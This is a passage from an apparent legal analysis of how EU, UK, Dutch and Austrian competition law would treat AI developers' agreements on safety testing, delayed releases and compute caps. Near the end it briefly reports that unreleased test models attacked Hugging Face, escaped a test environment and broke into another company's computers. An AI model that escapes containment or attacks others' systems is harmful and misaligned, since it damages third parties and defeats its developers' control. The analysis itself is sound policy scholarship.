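Developers might avoid some of these estimates by asking customers how much they would pay for a safer model. The European Commission accepts customer surveys as evidence of non-use value, and looks at the effect on customers overall. Suppose an agreement adds €1 to a monthly subscription, and customers would on average pay €1.50 a month for the assurance that every frontier model had passed the same tests. The agreement would benefit them as a group, even if many of them would pay nothing for that assurance.

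The Commission warns that people may pay more or less in practice than they say they would, so surveys should give enough context and account for what customers know and how they expect others to behave. Companies should also avoid projecting their own preferences onto customers, which would be a real risk for developers who worry about AI much more than most of their users do.

People are also bad at valuing differences in scale. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop birds from drowning in oil-polluted ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. AI customers might offer about the same amount to reduce the risk of a catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points as by 0.005, although this difference decided the result in the calculation above. So a survey could show that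 customers care about safety without showing that a particular agreement gave them enough of it.

Customers' current purchases are also weak evidence of how much they value safety. One person who pays more for a safer model gets almost no protection if more dangerous models remain on sale, so someone who fears a catastrophe may still sensibly choose the cheaper one. A survey could instead ask what customers would pay if every developer had to meet the standard. But their answers would include the value of their own protection, so adding the expected loss from the break-even calculation would count the same benefit twice.

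Many of the customers are businesses. A hospital may pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes, but this is ordinary use value. Its purchasing department has little reason to spend money on reducing a risk to society as a whole, even if the hospital's staff and patients would want it to. A survey that included business customers might therefore find that those who do most of the buying are willing to pay little to reduce such a risk.

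### Too strict or already too loose

Bellis (2023) welcomes the chapter but objects that the European Commission views agreements that may raise prices for users "with suspicion". Gassler describes the Commission's approach to benefits outside the market as strict. The cotton and fuel examples show that an agreement can fail because the people it helps live elsewhere, or because the companies' customers receive too small a share of the benefit, even if the total benefit exceeds the harm. Some of the companies that do the most for people other than their customers therefore have the weakest case.

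Critics who think the test is too loose doubt that competition authorities should make such judgements. Galli and Santoni (2026) explain in *Green Rules, Fragmented Fields* that authorities and judges know how to assess prices and efficiency, but have neither the mandate nor the methods to assess long-term effects spread across society and generations. Companies could also use sustainability claims to disguise coordinated pricing. If an agreement raises prices, poorer customers may no longer be able to afford the product, and these critics would rather leave that choice to elected politicians, who can use taxes and product rules.

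The case law gives the second group some support. In *MasterCard*, the Court of Justice held that benefits to cardholders could not by themselves offset harm to the shops that paid the card fees, in particular because the two groups were not substantially the same. Cardholders and shops were at least customers of the same payment system, whereas clean air does not belong to any market. The Commission has therefore gone beyond what the Court has approved, and a national court could refuse to follow it. *A fair share of sustainability benefits for consumers* (2024) also finds shortcomings in the methods for measuring non-use and collective benefits and examines how well both concepts fit the case law. Colangelo takes a middle position, noting that the Commission is cautious but does consider broader kinds of benefit.

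A recent case could have settled part of the dispute. Two football agents had challenged FIFA's rules for their profession. In an opinion of May 2025, Advocate General Emiliou, who advises the Court of Justice, argued that non-economic benefits can count under Article 101(3) if they have tangible positive effects on the relevant markets or closely connected ones. In his view, progress can include "ensuring that an equally tasty cake can be baked in future". He also suggested that "consumer" could mean anyone exposed to the relevant economic activity. Galli and Santoni note that this broad definition would ease the overlap requirement, which they call the principal bottleneck for sustainability exemptions. It would also allow AI developers to count nearly everyone whom a catastrophe would harm.

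The Court of Justice ruled on 16 July 2026 and left much of the assessment to the German court that had referred the case (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-209/23*, 2026). The Court indicated that limiting agents' ability to profit from market anomalies could produce efficiency gains (Batchelor, Terra and colleagues, *European Court of Justice Marks Pathway for Sports Associations’ Governance*, 2026). AI developers could argue that a race to release unsafe models is also a market failure and that correcting it is an efficiency. But FIFA's ban on approaching another agent's clients failed at the first condition, because it did not apply to the agents who already represented them (White & Case, *Three football cases before the CJEU*). An AI safety agreement would be open to the same objection if its founders exempted themselves from its rules. Neither law firm reports that the Court adopted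 the Advocate General's wider definition of "consumer", so developers could not rely on it.

Even if the Court did adopt it, AI developers would gain less than companies that protect people abroad. Counting everyone's losses instead of 60% of them lowers the required reduction in the yearly probability from about 0.042 to 0.025 percentage points, which is less than a factor of two. The two invented experts' estimates differed by a factor of ten. National rules that relax the fair-share test for environmental agreements would therefore solve only the smaller part of the developers' problem, even if they applied to AI.

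## Other European approaches and the agreements reviewed so far

The UK, the Netherlands and Austria have each relaxed the fair-share condition for certain green agreements. The conditional release agreement shows how these rules could help AI developers. In the invented calculation, using the more worried expert's estimate, customers' 60% share of the benefit was €7 million less than the €500 million the agreement would cost them, but society as a whole would gain a net €322 million.

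### The UK exception for climate agreements

The UK left the EU's competition regime at the end of 2020, but its ban on restrictive agreements still closely follows Article 101 and has the same four conditions for an exemption. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the ban, published guidance on environmental agreements on 12 October 2023. For most of these agreements, the CMA applies the same test as the Commission, so it counts only the customers' own share of the benefits.

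The CMA makes an exception for agreements that help to combat climate change. In its *Draft Sustainability Guidance document*, issued for comment in February 2023, it proposed to count "the totality of the benefits to all UK consumers arising from the agreement". If delivery companies agree to switch to electric vehicles and parcels become more expensive, the companies may set the whole benefit of lower emissions to people in the UK against the higher price, including the benefit to people who never order a parcel. They must show that this benefit is in line with legally binding requirements or well-established national or international targets, and that it offsets the harm. The other three conditions still apply.

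The final version contains the same exception. The CMA's *Green agreements guidance*, a summary for businesses, states more cautiously that benefits for all UK consumers "may be able to be considered". It also lists agreements that limit quality or innovation as very likely to be unlawful, so the pacing agreement would have as much trouble under UK law as under EU law.

If the exception covered AI safety and the invented figures described the UK, the conditional release agreement would pass with €322 million to spare. It would still fail on the less worried expert's estimate of the benefit, about €82 million.

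The CMA's final guidance might also help with the condition that some competition remain. If all the leading developers held back their most capable models at once, there might be no model above the agreed level on sale for a while. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the CMA requires "meaningful" competition to remain but accepts that a temporary elimination of competition need not rule out an exemption.

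A cap on training compute would save electricity, but far too little for developers to rely on the climate exception directly. If the cap prevented a training run that would have used 100 megawatts for 100 days, it would save 240,000 megawatt-hours. At 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, that would avoid 96,000 tonnes of emissions, worth about $18 million at the US estimate of $190 a tonne. The hypothetical cost of the pacing agreement was €20 billion a year. Most of the climate benefit would also go to people outside the UK, whom the CMA does not count.

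### Whether AI risk is exceptional in the same way

In its draft, the CMA describes climate change as "a special category of threat" because of the magnitude of the risk, the degree of public concern, the binding commitments of successive UK governments, and the prospect of devastating and immeasurable long-term harm once the climate passes certain tipping points. The CMA kept this reasoning after the consultation. *Green agreements*, by the economics consultancy Oxera, quotes the final text on the "exceptional nature of the harms posed by climate change".

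Much of this applies to catastrophic AI risk. An engineered pandemic would be devastating, and if people lost control of a highly capable AI system they might never regain it. The CMA's account of why companies need to cooperate fits even better. It worries that a company willing to abandon fossil fuels will hesitate because switching alone would put it at an immediate disadvantage. AI developers say the same about slowing down.

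The comparison is weakest on government commitments. The Climate Change Act 2008 binds the UK government to reach net zero emissions by 2050, and the UK has joined the Paris Agreement. AI has only the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU endorsed three weeks after the CMA published its guidance. Its signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, but set no target and took on no binding duty. A target matters because it shows that elected politicians have already decided how much of the harm to prevent. Without one, the CMA would have to decide how much AI safety customers should pay for while experts disagree about the size of the risk.

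Several respondents to the consultation asked the CMA to go beyond climate. In their joint submission, *CMA draft guidance on the application of the Chapter 1 prohibition* (2023), the charity ClientEarth and Holmes asked for the exception to cover "other systemic existential threats such as biodiversity loss", or at least for a promise to review the question soon. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb argued that the CMA's reasons also applied to other environmental damage, and that benefits should count worldwide.

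The CMA broadened its definition of a climate change agreement, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve's *Going green*, but did not extend the exception to other threats. This is strong evidence that it meant to limit the exception to climate change. Biodiversity loss is an environmental problem with scientific consensus behind it, and the Environment Act 2021 had already led to a legally binding target for halting the decline of species in England by 2030. If that was not enough for an exception, AI safety would hardly have qualified. The CMA also explained in its draft that it normally counts only customers' benefits because it wants to avoid "opening the door" to trading competition against other policy goals at some customers' expense, and each new exception would allow more such trade-offs.

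The CMA's legal argument extends further beyond climate than its policy does. In *Sainsbury's v Mastercard* (2020), the UK Supreme Court took the same view of card fees as the Court of Justice had in *MasterCard*. The CMA distinguishes the UK case because shops and cardholders were separate groups, whereas climate protection benefits society as a whole, including the customers who pay. An AI catastrophe would also harm society as a whole, so developers could use the same argument in a UK court without asking the CMA to extend its exception. No court has accepted the argument for climate agreements, though, and the CMA has partly allowed for being wrong by promising not to prioritise enforcement against them "in any event".

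### The Dutch rule on environmental damage

The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) had moved earlier, and in one respect further. In July 2020 it published draft guidelines with a special rule for "environmental-damage agreements". Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Dutch competition authority offers more leeway for environmental sustainability initiatives* (2020) gives two criteria: the agreement must aim "to prevent or limit any obvious environmental damage", and it must efficiently help meet a national or international standard that binds the government. Customers who pay more because of such an agreement need not be fully compensated.

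The ACM's main reason was that people who buy a polluting product help create the problem, so it is fair for them to bear some of the cost of solving it. This reasoning applies only partly to AI. Customers' payments finance the training of more capable models, but a person who uses a chatbot to draft letters does not cause a biological attack in the way that a driver causes smog, because someone else has to misuse the model.

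After consulting 27 stakeholders, the ACM published a second draft in January 2021 and explained the changes in its *Accompanying memo to the second draft version of the Guidelines*. Under the new draft, a concrete policy objective could replace a standard. The ACM argued that the standard or objective makes it legitimate to leave customers partly uncompensated, because a government or parliament has already endorsed the aim. It also helps with the calculations, since economists can derive a "shadow price" for pollution from the cost of meeting the target. The agreement must not cost consumers more than a government measure that achieves the same result.

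This rule does not cover the conditional release agreement. If it did, the agreement's shortfall of €7 million would not matter by itself. The ACM limits the rule to agreements about damage to the environment, including biodiversity, from producing and consuming goods and services. It requires full compensation for agreements about working conditions, animal welfare or human rights, and AI safety belongs with those if it counts as a sustainability objective at all. There would also be no standard from which to derive a price, because no government has set a target for the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe.

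In October 2023, after the Commission had adopted the Horizontal Guidelines, the ACM replaced its drafts with a policy rule. The ACM explains in *Businesses can collaborate in order to achieve sustainability goals* that a policy rule differs from guidance, which describes how it interprets the law. The new rule concerns the ACM's own oversight, so it governs which agreements the ACM pursues and does not settle what Article 101 permits. According to Conventus Law, the ACM intends to depart from the Commission by tolerating two kinds of agreement: certain environmental agreements that do not fully compensate customers, and agreements to comply with a binding national or European rule that the authorities have not fully implemented or enforced.

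AI developers might find the ACM's tolerance for compliance agreements more useful. The Commission's nearest equivalent covers only international treaties, whereas the AI Act is a binding European rule. If some developers neglected the tests that the Act requires and the regulator was slow to respond, the others could argue that a joint promise to comply should be tolerated too. They would first have to persuade the ACM that their promise was a sustainability agreement. Even then, the conditional release agreement would probably go too far, because the Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks but sets no common capability level above which they must delay release.

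The Dutch rule also offers limited protection to companies that operate across Europe. Stibbe's *Preventing environmental damage through sustainable cooperation* warns that companies may still face inconsistent enforcement because authorities differ on the fair-share condition. The ACM's tolerance does not bind the Commission and would not stop a customer from suing.

### The Austrian statute

Austria's parliament amended the Cartel Act in 2021 to add an exemption for sustainability agreements, Competition Policy International reports. Körber, a law professor in Cologne, quotes the new sentence in German. In translation, it provides that consumers also receive a fair share if the gain from better production, distribution or progress "contributes substantially to an ecologically sustainable or climate-neutral economy".

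This sentence removes the comparison that AI developers find so difficult, because companies do not have to show that customers gain more than they lose. If they show a substantial contribution to the goal, the law treats the fair-share condition as met. If parliament had written "a safe economy", the conditional release agreement would not have to make up its €7 million shortfall, and developers could succeed without estimating what a catastrophe would cost. But both goals in the statute are environmental, so it does not cover AI safety or living wages. The Austrian competition authority, the Bundeswettbewerbsbehörde, issued its final guidelines, *Leitlinien zur Anwendung von § 2 Abs 1 KartG auf Nachhaltigkeitskooperationen*, in September 2022 and labelled the legal statements in them non-binding.

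Even a wider Austrian clause would be little use to frontier AI developers. Under Regulation 1/2003, a national authority that applies its own cartel law to an agreement affecting trade between member states must also apply Article 101, and national law cannot permit what Article 101 prohibits. The clause can therefore decide a case only when the agreement does not affect such trade, as might be true of a few local bakeries that jointly switch to cleaner ovens. AI developers sell the same models in every member state, so their agreements would probably affect trade between them.

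### What authorities have reviewed

The authorities' reviews of actual agreements show how much they will accept better than their rules do. The table lists a dozen of the better-known reviews, including some from before the 2023 guidelines, because the agreements most like the conditional release agreement are older.

| Authority and year | Parties | What they wanted to agree | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
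| Netherlands, 2013 | Electricity producers | To close five old coal-fired power stations | Objection: benefits too small |
| Netherlands, 2015 | Supermarkets, poultry farmers and processors | To stop selling the cheapest chicken | Objection: benefits too small |
| Germany, 2022 | Dairy farmers | A surcharge on milk | Objection: a price agreement without a sustainability benefit |
| Germany, 2022 | Food retailers | Common goals on living wages for banana workers | No objection: voluntary, no exchange of prices |
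| Netherlands, 2022 | Energy network operators | A common carbon price for investment decisions | No objection |
| Netherlands, 2022 | Shell and TotalEnergies | A joint price for part of a carbon dioxide storage project | No action: benefits outweighed the restriction |
| Netherlands, 2022 | Soft-drink suppliers | To drop plastic handles from multipacks | Favourable |
| Germany, 2023 | Retailers, meat companies and farmers | A uniform premium for better animal welfare | Pressure to replace it with a recommendation |
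| UK, 2023 | Fairtrade Foundation and grocery retailers | Longer contracts with Fairtrade producers | Unlikely to break the law |
| UK, 2024 | WWF-UK and grocery retailers | To press suppliers to set emissions targets | No objection, after an assessment for exemption |
| European Commission, 2025 | Port operators | Joint purchasing and minimum specifications for electric equipment | No concerns, with safeguards |
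| European Commission, 2025 | Wine producers in Occitanie, France | Guide prices for wine made to environmental standards | Favourable, under the farming exemption |

The port agreement was the first sustainability agreement on which the Commission gave informal guidance under its revised 2022 notice. Ports lift and move containers with tall vehicles called straddle carriers, most of which run on diesel. High costs and poor compatibility between makers have held back electric versions, according to Paul Hastings' *Is coordination between competitors sustainable under EU antitrust law?*. APM Terminals, part of the shipping group Maersk, and several other operators proposed to pool some of their future orders and set minimum technical specifications. Industrial News' *European Commission issues guidance on joint purchasing and technical specifications* describes the expected gains as lower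 costs for ports, more predictable demand for manufacturers and chargers that work with different makes of vehicle.

The Commission saw no problem under Article 101 as long as the agreement contained certain safeguards. The case was easy because the operators cooperated on purchasing and remained free to compete for customers. Freshfields' *European Commission gives informal guidance on port equipment sustainability agreement* (2025) also notes that the scheme is open and voluntary. Because the operators did not need the exception, the Commission did not have to decide whether cleaner air could make up for harm to customers. AI developers could cite the letter if they jointly commissioned outside evaluators or agreed on minimum specifications for secure data centres, but it would not help them justify an agreement about when to release a model.

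The first UK review was similar. The Fairtrade Foundation wanted grocery retailers to offer longer supply contracts to Fairtrade producers. In a presentation, the CMA says it assessed the plan under the section of its guidance on agreements unlikely to break the law and mentions the small number of units involved.

The second UK request is closer to an agreement that relies on collective benefits alone. WWF-UK, a conservation charity, wanted retailers to press their suppliers to cut greenhouse gas emissions faster. The CMA considered the benefits under section 9 of the Competition Act, the UK counterpart of Article 101(3). Lower emissions do not make a supermarket's food better or cheaper, so the benefit was collective. But the retailers did not plan to agree on prices or to sell less, so the harm was small and a small benefit could offset it. The case does not show how the CMA would treat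 a more harmful restriction justified in the same way.

Authorities have occasionally accepted an agreement on price. Shell and TotalEnergies wanted to store industrial carbon dioxide in empty gas fields under the North Sea. They planned to offer roughly the first fifth of the capacity together at a joint price, because neither was confident enough to start otherwise. The ACM's *Second draft version* page lists the resulting no-action letter, dated 27 June 2022. The restriction covered only part of the project, and customers gained a storage service that did not yet exist. The immediate effect of the conditional release agreement is the opposite, because customers wait longer for something developers are ready to sell.

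The Occitanie wine producers could agree on guide prices because Article 210a, the farming exemption, does not require them to show that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits. Its main test is whether the restriction is indispensable to the higher standard. EU legislators had removed the obstacle, as Austria's parliament did for environmental agreements under Austrian law. The Commission could not have done this through guidelines.

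Three of the plans would have taken something away from customers: coal-fired electricity, cheap chicken and plastic handles. Only the plan to drop the handles, which hardly anyone would miss, received a favourable response.

The Dutch agreement to close coal-fired power stations is the nearest precedent for an AI agreement that limits output. In 2013, Dutch employers, unions, environmental groups and the government negotiated a national energy agreement, which included closing five coal-fired stations from the 1980s that provided about a tenth of the country's generating capacity. The Dutch competition authority (ACM) estimated that closing them early would raise electricity costs by about €75 million a year, while the reduction in harmful air pollution would be worth about €30 million a year. It gave no value to the lower carbon emissions, because the EU already capped total emissions.

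This agreement failed because the benefit the ACM could measure was too small, even though scientists had studied the pollutants for decades. AI developers who rely on an unmeasured probability would be in a weaker position. A wider definition of who benefits would not have saved the agreement. Practically everyone in the Netherlands buys electricity, so customers and beneficiaries were already the same people. The government later closed the stations through efficiency requirements, which competition law did not restrict.

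In the chicken case, supermarkets, farmers and processors had planned to replace ordinary chicken with meat from slower-growing birds that had slightly more space. The ACM asked customers what the change was worth to them. They were willing to pay about €0.82 more per kilogram, but the change would have cost them about €1.46, leaving them €0.64 worse off. Because the ACM used the average customer's willingness to pay, it gave the chickens' welfare only the value that people placed on it.

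None of the agreements that the authorities accepted both imposed a large cost on customers and relied only on benefits to society. Conventus Law calls the ACM's cases under its draft guidelines "not very spectacular or ground-breaking". This is partly because companies rarely ask an authority about a plan that their lawyers expect it to reject. AI developers would still be asking for something that no competition authority in Europe is known to have accepted.

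The reviews also take time. According to A&L Goodbody's *A turning point for sustainability cooperation under competition law*, the port operators proposed their initiative in December 2024, and the Commission issued its letter about seven months later, on 9 July 2025. Other companies could not read the reasoning until the public version appeared on 3 September, according to MLex's *Port operators see EU publish text of guidance on joint purchasing plan* (2025). The delay matters little for straddle carriers, which change slowly. But a developer that releases a model every four months would have launched at least one more before it knew whether it could lawfully agree to hold back a release.

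### Whether fear of the law stopped green projects

Supporters of the green rules argued that companies were abandoning useful projects because they feared competition law. The best-known figure comes from a 2020 survey of about 200 sustainability managers in Europe and the United States by the international law firm Linklaters. Of those surveyed, 57% said their company had dropped specific sustainability projects because the legal risk was too high. If the supporters were right, similar guidance on AI might lead companies to cooperate more on safety.

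Linklaters paid for the survey and sells advice on competition law, so it had an interest in showing that companies find the law difficult. The answers may still be accurate, but a bigger problem is that nobody independently checked the projects. Overly cautious lawyers may have stopped some harmless projects. Others may have resembled the Dutch coal plan, where the law stopped an agreement that would have cost customers more than it gave them. The managers who answered also had a professional stake in the projects, and may have cited "legal reasons" for dropping some that had become too expensive.

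Before writing its guidance, the UK's CMA also asked companies and their advisers for examples of green projects that the law had constrained or frustrated. Slaughter and May replied that the actual or perceived risk of a breach was restricting collaboration and slowing progress towards the UK's environmental goals. This was the judgement of a law firm whose clients wanted more freedom, and the firm did not quantify the loss. In its advice to the government, *Environmental sustainability and the UK competition and consumer regimes*, the CMA concluded only that uncertainty "could" have a chilling effect.

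The response to the new rules also suggests that fear of the law blocked fewer projects than the survey implies. If it had been holding back many sound projects, some of their sponsors might have asked for reassurance once the authorities offered it. But the Commission issued its first letter on a sustainability agreement two years after adopting the guidelines, and the CMA's presentation mentions only two requests. However, companies may have read the guidelines, decided that they needed no letter and gone ahead, in which case the guidance worked. They may also have decided that a seven-month review was not worth the trouble.

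The evidence for AI is even thinner. No comparable survey has covered the safety projects that developers abandoned for legal reasons. Such a survey would be more useful if it collected details of each project, because lawyers were probably too cautious if they warned against sharing test methods, but probably right if they warned against a joint cap on training compute.

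## When cooperation counts as necessary

An agreement that does more good than harm still fails Article 101(3) if companies could have achieved the same good without it. The European Commission examines this condition, indispensability, before it considers whether consumers get a fair share of the benefits. Article 101 prohibits unnecessary restrictions in any case, so their effects should not enter the comparison of benefits and harms.

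Developers would have to justify each restriction separately and show that no less restrictive method is economically practicable. Suppose the conditional release agreement also barred developers from cutting the price of their older models while a new model's release was delayed until its safeguards were ready. An authority could accept the delay and still reject the ban on price cuts.

### When the market fails to provide safety

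The European Commission expects each company to decide for itself how to achieve sustainability benefits. Cooperation is generally unnecessary when customers value those benefits, because the market rewards companies that choose well. Business customers, for example, want AI models that do not leak their data or delete their files, and developers already compete to offer them. An agreement on those qualities would need a further justification, such as reaching the goal sooner or more cheaply.

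The Commission accepts that an agreement may be indispensable if buyers find it hard to weigh future benefits against an immediate cost, as buyers of inefficient washing machines did. AI customers know little about the dangers that developers test for, but the obvious remedy is to inform them, so developers would have to explain why a label for tested models would not be enough. They could answer again that attackers would ignore the label.

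Even a well-informed customer has little reason to pay for protecting strangers. The Commission accepts that agreements may be necessary where market forces fail for this reason, and it mentions the "first mover disadvantage". Its narrow example is a company that spends money telling customers about a sustainable product, after which rivals sell similar products to the customers it has persuaded. A developer that delays a model to make it safer faces a different problem, because it loses customers to rivals that launch first, but the Commission's general wording about negative externalities covers it.

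The Commission's example also covers only an "initial phase", after which there may be enough demand for the sustainable product to support it without an agreement. AI developers would face the same temptation with every new model, so they would probably need a permanent agreement or a series of temporary ones. Economists disagree about how strongly rivalry discourages caution.

The developers' own conduct is some evidence against the claim that they need to cooperate. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, to vetted partners without needing an agreement with rivals. It did so to reduce misuse and give defenders time to adapt, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*. Developers could reply that Anthropic would find it much harder to keep this limit once a competitor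 offered the same abilities to everyone. They would need evidence of this, such as internal documents showing that a company shortened its tests because a rival was about to launch.

An agreement that bans all release of a new model restricts more than it has to if vetted partners, such as security companies, can use the model to find weaknesses before the public gets access.

### What the AI Act already requires

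When EU or national law requires each company to do something, the European Commission does not consider an agreement to do it indispensable, because the legislator has already decided that each company must comply individually. Companies may still agree on a standard substantially higher than the law requires. They may also cooperate to reach the law's goal faster or at lower cost, if the law leaves room for this and they continue to meet all its requirements.

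Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, mitigate their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The evaluations must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A model counts as having systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 computing operations to train, unless its provider can show that it poses no such risk. The duties also cover open models with systemic risk (Uuk 2026: *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*).

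The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help demonstrate compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories examine at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Each company decides in advance how much risk is acceptable and promises not to go ahead with a model that exceeds that level.

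| Agreement | What each developer must already do | What the agreement adds |
|---|---|---|
| Testing standard | Evaluate its own models for systemic risks | The same minimum tests for everyone |
| Conditional release agreement | Mitigate the risks and, under the Code, hold a model back if they are unacceptable by its own criteria | A common capability level and a common safeguard standard |
| Pacing agreement | Nothing comparable | A limit on compute or capability |

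The best justification for the testing standard is that common tests are cheaper to develop and produce comparable results. It cannot be justified by claiming that developers would otherwise not test. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, argues that evaluations will be useful across borders only if a regulator in one country can interpret what an evaluator in another has found. The Act calls for "standardised protocols", and the Code serves as a stopgap until official European standards exist. The Code's signatories also recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, so the law appears to leave room for cooperation.

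Developers could not treat the common tests as a substitute for their legal duties, which the Commission's AI Office enforces. A model that controls laboratory robots may have dangers that no shared test covers, and its developer must still look for them. If the participants came to believe the AI Office would never demand more than the common minimum, their agreement would begin to resemble the carmakers' agreement in *Car Emissions*.

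The conditional release agreement could add more, because the Act sets no common capability level. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, criticises the Act for leaving key decisions about the content of systemic risk to private companies. This leaves competitors something to agree on. But if one developer would hold its model back under its own criteria and another would release a similar model, the agreement changes only the second developer's behaviour. If the second developer's criteria are too lax to satisfy the Act, the AI Office should intervene. If they are lawful, the first developer must explain why its view of the risk should bind a competitor.

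The best reply is that the law sets a minimum and the agreement deliberately goes well beyond it, as the Commission allows. This is convincing if the common safeguards are much better than what the AI Office accepts, but not if they roughly match what most signatories of the Code already do.

The pacing agreement does not repeat any legal duty, since the 10^25 threshold triggers obligations without limiting how much compute a company may use. But developers would have to show that less restrictive measures, such as common tests and safeguards, would leave a serious danger that only slower progress could reduce. They would also have to justify letting the largest training run no more than double in a year, when tripling might be safe and any growth at all might be dangerous. Amodei's argument that safety research needs time supports some delay but does not justify a particular limit.

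Developers have one good argument that release rules are not enough. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July had not gone through any release process, because the attack happened during a test. Rules about what companies may sell don't address harm from a model that is still inside the company that built it.

### Models that never leave the company

It is disputed whether the AI Act deals with that danger. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement, in its technical report on the attack, that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role". Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development until a company places the model on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are marketed. A company places a model on the market when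 it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business.

Stijn Huijts, a competition lawyer at Geradin Partners, concludes that the Act generally does not cover internal research models or pre-market tests, so incidents in test environments may fall outside it. He sees a similar gap in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because an internal model is not part of the service it regulates. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, attributes the gap to legislators who had in mind a finished product, not one that its developer keeps training and testing.

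Andrš argues that companies cannot assume a model falls outside the Act because they keep it in-house. The Act's text gives her some support. Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, exempts a company that uses its own model for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot may well be essential to it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models also treat a model's life cycle as starting with its main training run, long before it goes on sale.

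An official explains in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, which covers the summer's incidents, that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This is sensible policy, but it is hard to find in the Act's text, because an agent that breaks into another company's computers causes damage there without anyone having supplied it to a customer.

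Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* notes that the exclusion for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions. That does not solve the problem either, because the Act defines such a test as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and an escape is an accident. The narrow reading therefore seems better for a model that a company uses only for research, but it is much weaker for one that already helps to build or run the company's products.

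The Commission's inquiries have not settled the point. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, less than a month after gaining that power. Some requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

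In October the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the requests on security had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Hardwareluxx reports that the Commission had not established any breach. The Office's scientific advisory panel met again on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

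The AI Office could go much further. It can evaluate models itself and require companies to reduce risks, and in extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building its own secure test environments. If the Commission used these powers quickly and often, developers would find it harder to argue that only an agreement could stop a reckless rival.

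The dispute over whether the AI Act covers internal models matters for competition law because an agreement can add more where the Act covers less. A joint promise to test dangerous agents only on computers without internet access goes beyond the law if the Act does not apply to internal research models, but partly repeats the duty to mitigate risks if it does. Developers might not need the exception for this promise, because it restricts so little competition. They almost certainly would need it for a joint limit on using AI to build better AI, and a narrow reading of the Act would help them there.

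### The waterbed effect

An agreement cannot be necessary for a benefit it does not produce. Under the EU's Emissions Trading System, power stations and factories need an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the EU caps the number of allowances. If one company cuts its emissions, others can use the allowances it no longer needs, so total emissions stay the same. The European Commission calls this the waterbed effect, because pressing down on one part makes another rise.

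The effect disappears if the authorities also withdraw allowances. Since 2019 the EU has moved part of the surplus into a reserve, and since 2023 it has cancelled some of the allowances in it, so a cut by one company can now reduce emissions permanently, though often by less than the company claims.

No cap limits total AI development, so others will not necessarily replace what the signatories of an agreement give up, but some replacement is likely. Manufacturers cannot quickly increase their output of the most advanced chips, so if the signatories of a pacing agreement ordered fewer, developers outside it could buy the rest, much as a factory buys spare allowances. Customers who wanted a more capable model could switch to a foreign developer or to an open-weight model run on their own computers. Researchers who disliked the slower pace could change employers.

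A cap on compute would also become less effective as developers find ways to do more with less, because outsiders could match the signatories with fewer chips. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it said it had trained cheaply, a Commission spokesperson told Pinsent Masons that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". He was discussing the threshold in the AI Act, but the same point applies to a cap.

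In an invented example, outsiders replace half of what the signatories forgo, and their models are equally dangerous. The agreement then achieves half of the apparent reduction in risk. In the earlier calculation, the conditional release agreement had to reduce the yearly probability of a catastrophe by 0.025 percentage points to break even, counting everyone's losses. With this replacement, the signatories would have to cut their own contribution to that probability by 0.05 points.

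Outsiders may also be less careful. If they replace only 40% of what the signatories give up, but their models are three times as dangerous for the same amount of use, they add 120 units of risk for every 100 that the signatories remove. The agreement then makes the world slightly more dangerous.

However, developers who are behind learn from those ahead by studying their published methods and training new models on the answers of existing ones. If the leaders slow down, their followers have less to copy and may slow down too. This could offset some of the replacement, especially in the first year or two, but it would do little to slow a rival that is almost level with the leaders and has its own research programme.

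Signatories to the testing standard would lose the least business to outsiders, since few customers would change supplier over a delay of a few weeks. Signatories to the pacing agreement would lose the most, because they would forgo more each year and give outsiders a growing reason to take their place. The agreement's supporters would try to recruit every serious developer. That would leave fewer outsiders to replace the signatories, but it would also remove the competition that the last condition of Article 101(3) requires.

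### How much competition must remain

The fourth condition, that some competition must remain, applies however large an agreement's benefits are. The European Commission accepts that even an agreement covering a whole industry can meet it if the participants still compete vigorously on at least one important parameter. If they stop competing on quality or variety, for example, competition on price may be enough. They may also withdraw one variant of a product, or abandon a polluting technology, if they still compete on the price or quality of what remains.

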